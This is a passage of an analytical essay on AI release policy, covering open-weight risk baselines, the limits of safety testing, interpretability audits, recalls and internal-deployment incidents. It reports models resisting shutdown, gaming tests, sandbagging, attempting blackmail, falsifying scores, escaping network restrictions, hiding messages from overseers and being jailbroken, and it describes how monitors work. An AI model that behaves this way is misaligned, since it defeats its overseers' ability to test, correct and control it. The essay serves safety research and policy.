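Measurement error makes the problem worse. OpenAI found that the uncertainty on some of its tests was several percentage points, so a real increase of 5% might not show up. Ten careful developers could each report no detectable difference from the previous model even as the increases added up.

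In its paper on gpt-oss, OpenAI wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open releases could bring risk to "high or critical levels" even if no single release increased it by much.

The baseline has risen a long way. In August 2025, no model OpenAI tested could complete an attack on its simulated networks without hints. By the following summer, Kimi K3 had completed an attack on the British and American testers' simulated network. The networks were different, so the results aren't a precise measure of progress. But a developer that compares a new model with Kimi K3 could publish one much better at hacking than gpt-oss and still report no added risk.

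One reply is to combine marginal risk with a fixed ceiling, a level of danger above which a developer won't publish a model, whatever else is available. The developer then can't excuse publishing a dangerous model by pointing to one that is already out. OpenAI used both approaches with gpt-oss, testing it against the "High" level and against other models.

However, a ceiling can move too. OpenAI defines "High" partly by whether a model gives beginners meaningful help they would not otherwise have. If the comparison includes the latest open models, the capability needed to reach "High" rises as those models improve. A developer could prevent this by always comparing against the tools available in one stated year.

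Existing limits are often vague. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the leading American companies' safety policies sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. A company without a numerical threshold can reinterpret its limit when a competitor releases a stronger model.

Those who would judge a release by its marginal risk can argue that a ceiling achieves little once another company has crossed it. But if that always justified a release, one reckless company could lift the restriction for everyone. The next model to cross the ceiling might also be cheaper to run or easier to adapt. A sensible exception would require evidence that the new model doesn't make the ability easier to use, which is roughly what Thinking Machines Lab looked for.

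Another reply is that defences improve too. Thinking Machines Lab argues that a model too risky to publish today could become safer to publish later as people patch their systems and build better protections. Ten releases over several years might then raise dangerous ability by 63% without raising the chance of a successful attack by as much. This argument is more plausible for software than for biology, where defences take years to develop. The lab admits that it hasn't yet settled how to measure whether society is ready for the next model.

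An easier improvement would be for developers to report how the model compares with both the best open model available now and the best from a fixed date, say two years earlier. The first comparison shows what withholding the model would achieve today, and the second shows how much risk the industry as a whole has added since then.

### What tests before release can miss

Even a developer with the right baseline may underestimate what others will get out of its model. OpenAI lists several reasons its test of gpt-oss could have done so. It used a fairly small set of training data that covered some skills poorly, gave the model simple tools, and did not try putting back the dangerous documents it had filtered out before training. Copies of the weights may also circulate for years after a developer's test, and anyone who has them can keep experimenting with better tools each year.

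An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many times they can try. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional-level hacking challenge to solve three-quarters of them. It thought needing that many attempts would deter someone who wants to stay hidden on a live system, but a well-funded attacker could afford them when searching published software for flaws.

A small number of failed tests is weak evidence that a model can't do something. If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time will fail ten times in a row in about one case in 20. Someone who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of at least one success even if each attempt works only 1% of the time. These calculations assume the attempts are independent. If a model makes the same mistake every time, more attempts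 won't help.

Zhang argues that developers should state in advance what kind of attacker a test represents. He proposes describing the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment, money and time. OpenAI's description of its imagined attacker covers several of these, so a reader can tell that the results might not hold for a government with far more than a few million dollars. A finding of "no added risk" that doesn't specify an attacker is harder to interpret, since a model may be useless to an expert but very helpful to a student.

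The most direct way to measure how much a model helps beginners is an uplift trial, in which people attempt a task with and without the model. Zhang lists uplift trials, automated tests and attempts by experts to elicit harmful behaviour as the three main methods. OpenAI's paper relies on automated tests, and most of its biology questions were harmless stand-ins for the difficult steps in making a weapon. A beginner could have correct answers to all of these questions and still fail in the laboratory, or succeed with correct answers to only some of them.

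Ruling out danger may also get harder as models improve. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic can at least watch for such use, because it hosts the model. A developer with the same doubt about a model it planned to release with open weights would have to treat the uncertainty itself as a reason to wait.

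Developers can test only for uses they think of. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that people discovered only after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model, that it could generate child sexual abuse material. That misuse seems foreseeable now, so developers have good reason to ask outsiders with different experience to look for dangers before release.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser before users had received the fixes. Its developer, Z.ai, may have known about this ability, since it had warned organisations about vulnerabilities before publishing the model. But general scores for hacking would not necessarily reveal it, because the danger depends partly on the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it to users.

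Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for test awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that this awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level in a few months.

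Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, ran into this problem when it tested a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being tested, so it might act differently in normal use. It was the most used model on OpenRouter in the week after its release.

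This weakens tests of how a model tends to behave more than tests of what it can do. A model can behave well just for a test, but it can't write a working exploit without the skill. It could still hide a skill by deliberately doing badly, and removing its refusals would not necessarily stop that. Training it to succeed at the dangerous task, as OpenAI did, probably makes a skill harder to hide than removing refusals alone does.

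Despite these problems, worst-case tests can change a release decision. A developer that finds serious danger has a strong reason to withhold the weights, and the limits of testing barely weaken that reason. Finding none may be enough to justify publishing the weights of a model well below every ceiling, but the remaining doubt should count more against publishing as a model gets closer to a ceiling.

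### Who tests, and who publishes the results

Few developers of open models appear to do this work. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing tests were designed for closed models and so miss risks particular to open ones. They propose more suitable approaches and check 37 families of open models released from January 2025 to April 2026 against them. Only one family met all four of their criteria, and most met none. The standard is demanding, so a developer could fail it and still have done a good deal of ordinary safety testing.

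In a larger count, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked at 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine models had results available by launch. Results published later can help people choose a model, but they can't inform any outside judgement about whether to release it.

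SemiAnalysis searched model cards, release notes and technical reports. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the firm counted only a specific figure or finding about a named model, on subjects such as harmful answers, refusals or dangerous abilities. It did not count general claims that a model had been tested, and it did not apply a flagship model's results to other sizes and versions.

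These rules make sense for someone who wants to know about a particular model, but they keep the percentage low. If a company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes results for the largest, it gets credit for one release out of eight. The total also includes 116 research models and goes back to 2021, when few models were capable enough to need worst-case tests. Therefore, 3.6% is a poor estimate of how often Chinese companies publish results for their most powerful models.

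SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public tests of dangerous abilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The firm gave no comparable figures for American companies, though The Indian Express notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their main releases.

The SemiAnalysis count measures public disclosure, and companies may have tested in private, as Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*. DeepSeek, for instance, says in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but when it released V3.2 in December 2025, its report on the model mentioned no safety tests before release. Transformer said that skipping them would be extremely irresponsible, but acknowledged that outsiders couldn't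 know whether DeepSeek had.

Readers also cannot match some Chinese test results to particular models. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says the institute's tests have found serious risks but it anonymises most of the results. A clinic choosing among the models therefore cannot learn from those results which ones did badly, though the companies may know.

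An untested model may reach attackers before anyone knows what it can do. If the developer tested privately and acted on what it found, the public may be just as safe as if it had published the results. But without published results, outsiders can't check whether the developer chose a convenient baseline or tested against a weak attacker.

Developers can publish useful results without helping attackers. OpenAI described its altered versions of gpt-oss only in general terms and kept their weights private, but still reported scores, comparison models and the tests' weaknesses. According to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), DeepSeek's December 2026 policy provides for testing models intended for download with the protections of its online service switched off. Outsiders can judge how thorough those tests are only if DeepSeek reports them in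 as much detail as OpenAI did.

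## Whether interpretability is ready to be required

Interpretability isn't yet reliable enough for a law to require a clean result before release. But it has sometimes revealed problems that weren't apparent from a model's answers, and some of its methods are now cheap. A law could reasonably require developers of the most capable models to use it, report what they learned and help outsiders examine the models' internals.

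The main argument for a requirement is that behavioural tests can't rule out that a model behaves well only when tested. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares relying on such tests to finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them. Their answers may reveal something, but terrorists have an obvious reason to lie. A model's internal activity gives a developer evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers.

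### What each tool could tell a developer

Interpretability tools read or change a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that pass between its layers.

A probe is a small program that learns to recognise one property in a model's activations. To build a probe for dishonesty, researchers record the activations while the model gives honest and dishonest answers, then train the probe to tell the two apart. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the results and classifies the answer as dishonest if the total passes a threshold. Before release, a developer could use a probe to check whether its model recognises when it is being tested for safety. But a probe can detect only what it learned from its training examples, and good examples of a capable model deceiving people on its own initiative are scarce.

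Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled examples. They address a difficulty called superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features, each of which is a pattern across many neurons that ideally stands for one concept. It then describes any activation h as a sum of a few of them:

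h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a feature from the dictionary, each a is the strength of that feature, and nearly all the strengths are zero. A developer could use the dictionary to see which concepts were active when a model did something suspicious, including concepts nobody had thought to look for. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. A search of the dictionary could therefore miss deceit because the relevant feature isn't in it.

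Circuit tracing follows the steps a model takes between a question and an answer. Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with the feature for "capital" to produce Austin. A developer could use circuit tracing to check whether the reasons a model gives for a medical recommendation are the ones that produced it. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

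Steering changes a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic strengthened Claude's feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. A developer could weaken the features that represent being tested and see whether the model still behaves well. This addresses test awareness more directly than the other tools do.

### What has become of Amodei's forecast

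Amodei wanted interpretability tools to become an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably catch a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He said he would bet strongly on getting there within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei worried that extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready.

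The date for Anthropic's goal has not passed, but by late 2026 the field was still well short of it. That July, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reviewed a new Anthropic method in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. He was enthusiastic about the method and wanted to use it on Gemini, but he didn't expect it to reliably flag everything important in a model, and he wrote that basically no existing interpretability technique does.

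Amodei preferred a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability to test its models before release. He thought a legal requirement to scan models would make little sense at that stage, because it wasn't clear what a law should tell companies to do. Researchers have since learned much more about what interpretability tools can find, mostly by hiding problems in models and searching for them.

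### Searching for a planted goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a secret objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Developers often train a model by using a second one, called a reward model, to score its answers. Marks and colleagues taught their model that reward models give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to write answers that would earn these higher scores and to hide from users that it was doing so.

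*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model requests. This is good evidence that auditors need more than the ability to send requests. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data for clues, and Amodei credits only some of them with using interpretability tools productively. With four teams and one model, luck may also have affected the result.

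In a later game, auditors looked for models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models' answers alone were not enough to show which ones were sandbagging, so a worst-case test that relies on answers could miss a hidden ability.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built many more targets. They trained 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess to it. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it.

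The investigator could chat with each model and use one additional set of tools. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any was right. They repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using any activations. With this tool, another AI model wrote many varied fragments of text, and the target continued them outside the usual chat format, where the training against confessing had less effect.

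The interpretability tools did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, five of the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the most effective training against confession, the same tools lowered the investigator's success rate by three to four percentage points compared with chat alone. Steering the models towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

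Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and the investigator noticed this in one of 16 runs by chatting with it. Sparse autoencoders raised that to eight, and an "activation oracle", a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. But two of the tools that only prompted the model reached 15. None of the interpretability tools helped with a model that only praised Anthropic's researchers, while one of the prompting tools exposed the favouritism in nearly every run.

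Some of these failures came from the investigator rather than the tools. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder gave a strong clue by picking up features for the format of programming tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might get more out of the same tools.

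The experiment may also overstate how well auditors would do in practice. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that are fairly easy to read, whereas a bad tendency that develops throughout training might be more diffuse. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a problem in a sound model. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs one correct diagnosis rather than ten guesses.

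### What Anthropic saw inside its own models

The method Nanda reviewed is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues present in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It turns the activations at any layer into a list of words the model is disposed to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. It works in three steps:

1. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, where the model chooses its words.
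2. They average this effect over about a thousand ordinary texts, which gives one table of numbers per layer. In symbols, J = E[∂h_final/∂h], where h is the activation at that layer, h_final is the activation at the last layer and E means the average.
3. To read a new activation, they multiply it by J, convert the result into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, and look at the words with the highest scores.

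Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a well-known test in which Claude works as an email assistant and learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", so the model had apparently registered that the story was made up.

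Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 test runs. Normally, a developer could conclude from this with 95% confidence that the true rate in such a test is below about 1.7%. The researchers then removed the directions for words like "fake", "fictional" and "scenario" from the model's activations and ran the test again. The model wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (7%). In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5 reported a similar pattern in 2025.

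This is probably the best evidence for an interpretability duty, because the problem did not show up in the 180 clean runs. However, Nanda points out that removing these directions might only stop the model from writing that it is being tested. Since a model reads its own reasoning as it works, that alone could change what it does next. He still expects some of the effect to be real, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail even when it didn't mention a test.

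A rough calculation supports him. The unaltered model did not mention a test in about 52 of its runs. If it had a 7% chance of attempting blackmail in each of those, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been only about 2%. This assumes that the 52 runs were otherwise comparable to the altered model's runs, which they may not have been.

Gurnee and colleagues also read transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. As it typed the false numbers, the lens showed "manipulation". In another, it failed to find a flaw in some software and decided to invent one, and the lens showed "panic" and "fake" before the model had written anything about deception. An auditor could have caught the false scores by reading what the model did. The lens adds some evidence that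 the model wasn't making an honest mistake, which affects how a developer should correct it. Nanda doesn't regard these cases as strong evidence that the lens is useful in practice, and he suspects it would raise many false alarms.

A case involving Claude Opus 4.5 impressed Nanda more. An auditor fed the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored them and described made-up research progress instead. The lens showed "injection" and "fake", which suggests that the model had taken the results for an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda wrote that he would not have thought of this explanation on a first reading. He expects the lens to be better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

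The researchers then examined the model from the 2025 game. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its activations even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared in a comparison model without the secret objective. Those words would have given an auditor an excellent clue to the objective, which took the human teams much longer to work out. Nanda warns, though, that artificial training of this kind tends to keep the trained topic constantly active inside a model, so a real hidden goal might be harder to see.

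A different model had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved in longer programming work. The lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" when the model began to answer ordinary programming requests, revealing something the chat tests missed. On requests unrelated to programming, the lens showed no sign of a problem, so a developer using it would still have to guess which subjects to examine.

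The lens also finds only concepts that match a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Much of what a model does is automatic and doesn't pass through the activity the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that this might also be true of undesirable behaviour that a model has learned thoroughly.

### Mixed results and missing pass marks

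Google DeepMind's interpretability team also had disappointing results in 2025, when it tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. Simple probes did better, especially on kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders and later began judging methods by whether they help with a concrete safety task.

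Probes are also interpretability tools, so this result counts against one popular method rather than the whole field. The researchers were also looking for a property they already knew they wanted to detect, which is where probes work best. Nanda still calls sparse autoencoders useful, though limited and flawed, and expects the Jacobian lens to help in much the same settings. A 2024 law requiring sparse autoencoders would now be outdated.

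A larger obstacle is that nobody has agreed on what result a model would need to pass. In the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 7% of runs, but only after researchers had altered its activations, and only in a contrived story. Regulators might disagree about whether this reveals a dangerous tendency that the model normally conceals or damage done by the alteration. To set a pass mark, they would have to decide which tendencies count, which interventions are fair and how often a model may fail.

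A requirement to scan models for dangerous goals would have to allow for false alarms. Suppose one model in 100 has a dangerous hidden goal, and a scan flags 90% of those models and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 models, the scan would flag nine of the ten dangerous ones and 99 of the other 990, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be dangerous. The real figures are unknown because researchers can measure error rates only on models whose faults they planted.

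### Three forms the duty could take

The law could require a developer to reach a particular finding, to make an effort and report it, or to give others the means to examine the model.

| Duty | What the developer would have to do | Whether it could work now | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a finding | Show from the model's internals that it has no dangerous hidden tendency | No, since no method has known error rates on ordinary models | A developer could pass by using a weak tool |
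| Make and report an effort | Examine the model with suitable tools and publish the results and their limits | Yes, for developers with the staff to do it | The work could become a formality |
| Give others the means | Supply the access, tools and earlier versions that outsiders need | Yes, most easily for open-weight models | Outsiders may look too late or not at all |

A duty to reach a finding would be unfair to careful developers, who know they can't honestly certify what the law would require. It could also reduce safety if a certificate persuaded people to connect a model to sensitive systems without other precautions. But a developer that finds strong signs of a hidden goal should investigate further before release, even though the method is imperfect, as it would after a worrying result in any other test.

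The duty to make an effort is close to what Amodei proposed in 2025, and it goes a step further than the EU's code of practice, which leaves interpretability optional. Large developers no longer have a good argument that the work takes too many resources. Nanda's team built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 short texts. They also tried it on a model with 397 billion weights, which took about an hour on eight high-end chips, although they didn't check that version thoroughly. A careful audit would take skilled people much longer. Still, a precaution that takes a few experts weeks can be worthwhile even if it has only a modest chance of preventing serious harm.

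To keep the work from becoming a formality, the law could require a developer to test its auditors as well as its model. The developer would plant faults in private copies of the model, as Marks and colleagues did with one fault, and see how many could be found with the tools in question by auditors who didn't know what had been planted. It would then publish the success rate alongside the audit of the real model. A finding of no hidden goals is much stronger evidence from auditors who found eight of ten planted faults than from auditors who found two.

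The developer shouldn't be able to choose only faults that are easy to find. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future model with a real problem. An outside evaluator could choose the faults and the training methods.

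### Giving others the means to look inside

Google DeepMind gave an example of the third duty in December 2025 when it released Gemma Scope 2, a large collection of sparse autoencoders and related tools for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Training such tools for every layer of a model takes a lot of computing power, so a university laboratory that could easily run Gemma 3 might not be able to afford to train them. With the tools already made, researchers can start looking for problems at once.

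The third duty is easy to define and check because it only requires a developer to publish working tools. Google didn't have to prove anything about Gemma 3 to do this. But it released most of the Gemma 3 models in March 2025, nine months before the tools, so anything outsiders discovered with Gemma Scope 2 came too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. A law that adopted this form of the duty should require developers to provide the tools at release, or earlier to chosen evaluators.

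Developers can also share methods. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company published code for the Jacobian lens and worked with Neuronpedia, an interpretability platform, on a public demonstration that uses open-weight models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Claude's weights remain private, so people outside Anthropic cannot use the code to examine Claude.

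Publishing weights therefore fulfils part of the third duty, even if the developer supplies nothing else. The sparse autoencoders in *AuditBench* came from Goodfire, which released them in January 2025, about a month after Meta published Llama 3.3. Outsiders can also check whether a method works beyond the company that invented it. Using Qwen, Nanda's team reproduced several of Anthropic's results but failed to reproduce those on poetry and arithmetic, perhaps because Qwen is a weaker model or because the team made mistakes.

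Open weights also help people who adapt or use a released model. Someone with both the original model and a fine-tuned version can compare their activations. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent used this comparison to identify the subject a model had been fine-tuned on, far more accurately than by questioning the model. If a clinic were offered a "medical" model of uncertain origin, it could have someone run this check. The check might reveal that the model had also learned something unexpected, but not whether its advice is safe.

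Outsiders who have only a model's final weights lack much of the evidence. Every team that succeeded in the 2025 game had access to the training data, and developers of open-weight models usually withhold theirs. Gurnee and colleagues compared four stages of the cheating model's training to learn when signs of deceit first appeared, which someone with only the finished model can't do. A developer could fill part of this gap with little effort by also publishing the model as it was before safety training, but then misusers wouldn't have to remove the refusals themselves.

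Interpretability tools can also help people misuse a model, since anyone who can steer it towards honesty can steer it away from refusing. This adds little risk for an open-weight model, whose refusals are easy to remove anyway. It matters more if the developer's case for release depends on unlearning, which these tools can also defeat.

Publishing weights also doesn't oblige anyone to study them. Researchers tend to study a few popular models, and a hospital may well choose one that none of them has examined. If they find a hidden goal a month after release, it is too late to withhold the model. A developer could instead give interpretability researchers a month before release to examine the model's activations, training data and earlier versions. Thinking Machines Lab similarly arranged outside tests of Inkling's behaviour before releasing it.

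## Whether keeping the weights closed lessens the duty

If researchers find a hidden goal in a hosted model a month after release, the developer can still withdraw the model. Some people conclude that closed developers owe less work before release, because they can watch how people use a model, patch its faults and switch it off. Others reply that this control often fails, so open and closed developers owe the same work.

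Judging by the events of 2026, a developer that keeps its weights closed can reasonably leave some alignment and interpretability work until after release if the harm would build up slowly and the company would notice it. It can't reasonably postpone work on sudden harms, or on what a model might do inside the company before any customer has used it.

### What control after release is worth

OpenAI has treated a release it couldn't reverse as a reason for more testing. When it delayed gpt-oss in July 2025, its head of research, Aidan Clark, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Deprecating a model means retiring it, which OpenAI can do with any model on its own servers.

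The value of that power depends on how the harm happens. Suppose a hosted medical assistant gives ten patients a day a wrong dose. If the developer notices after 30 days and corrects the fault a day later, about 310 patients get a wrong dose. If the model were open-weight and its users never installed the correction, the same fault would affect 3,650 patients in a year. But suppose a hosted model gives one person the missing step in making a pathogen. Finding out a month later might help the police, but the developer can't take the answer back.

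Anthropic's bans on people who had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development fall somewhere between these cases. The company could refuse them further help, but it had probably answered some of their requests before it recognised the pattern. For this kind of danger, even a developer that keeps its weights closed needs safeguards that work from the day of release.

### The recall of Claude Fable 5

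Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government applied export controls to both, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. *Fable's return and fallout* calls this the first time government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

The recall was fast. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The software developer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message every minute, and the model stopped working for him at 9:59 p.m.

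The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Government testers at CAISI examined the safeguards before and after the change. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks.

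Moonshot could not have done the same for every copy of its open-weight Kimi K2.6. The security company Mindgard jailbroke the model and got it to produce bomb-making instructions. According to CBS News, Mindgard told Moonshot but had not heard back.

However, the Fable 5 recall is poor evidence that closed developers will withdraw a dangerous model themselves, because outsiders found the bypass and the government ordered the suspension. Anthropic thought the danger was minor, since every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. The suspension may have deprived customers of a useful model for little benefit, but if Anthropic was wrong about the danger, it would have left a dangerous model running without the order.

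To make such decisions less arbitrary, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale for scoring jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much more a jailbreak lets the user do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could find the technique.

Being able to recall the model also didn't lead Anthropic to do less work before release. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. The new classifier blocks even more coding requests that are harmless.

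Hosting the model changed the kind of work Anthropic had to do. Anthropic could leave dangerous abilities in the model and put safeguards around them, which would not have been enough if the weights had been open.

### Harm before any release

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and on a more capable unreleased model. The public had access to neither, as Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out.

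OpenAI had trouble watching its own systems. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), its agents had left each other notes for months on a message board that employees didn't know about. OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that checking agents' logs is a basic part of monitoring.

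Another unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) admits that the company's existing tests had missed the failures that appeared when employees used a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

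Closed developers other than OpenAI also had such problems. MacCarthy cites a UK AISI report in which an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source software project and, when discovered, tried to hide what it had done. Meta disclosed the break-in by its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 on 5 August, almost four weeks after making the model available to the public.

These incidents support extending the duty to training and internal use, as Amodei proposed in November. OpenAI had partly accepted this before the attack. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" danger level. For a model at the "Critical" level, it requires the company to have safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model. According to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also added an alignment test that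 the model had to pass before employees could use it.

OpenAI has also made its monitoring much stronger. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. This is a practical use of interpretability, but it looks for signs of trouble during use rather than certifying a model in advance. The system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it monitors.

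On 20 September a model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI now has a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The control does not shorten the time someone takes to decide to give that instruction.

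Monitoring may get harder as models improve. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model writing out its reasoning, including any plan to cheat. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was harder to monitor in this way despite its better alignment scores. If a developer relies on catching misbehaviour after release but expects to catch less of it, it should do more alignment work beforehand.

The blogger thezvi makes a broader objection in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. He praises OpenAI for taking its model offline, but distinguishes finding the underlying cause of each failure from repeatedly patching the same problem. He thinks a company that only patches will eventually have a model it can't catch. This is a prediction, but the September escape happened even though OpenAI had strengthened its controls after the July one.

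### Stolen weights

A closed developer's control also depends on keeping its weights secret. Transformer warns that a malicious employee could pass them to a foreign government, and considers AI companies' cybersecurity inadequate. Theft would end that control just as publication does, but without giving independent researchers and defenders access to the model. A thief might also take an internal test version that has no refusals to remove.

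Suppose publishing a model's weights would cause $200 million of expected harm, and there is a 5% chance that someone steals them if the developer keeps them closed. If theft would do as much harm as publication, keeping the weights closed still leaves $10 million of expected harm. The figure could be higher, because anyone able to steal from a leading AI company is probably more dangerous than the average person who downloads a model.

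Developers who keep their weights closed therefore also need to know what their models could do without safeguards, if only to decide how much to spend on security. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the copies it saves during training, but encryption would not stop a rival from distilling the model through the public service. MacCarthy notes that distillation can also remove a closed model's safety mechanisms.

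### When alignment results stopped a release

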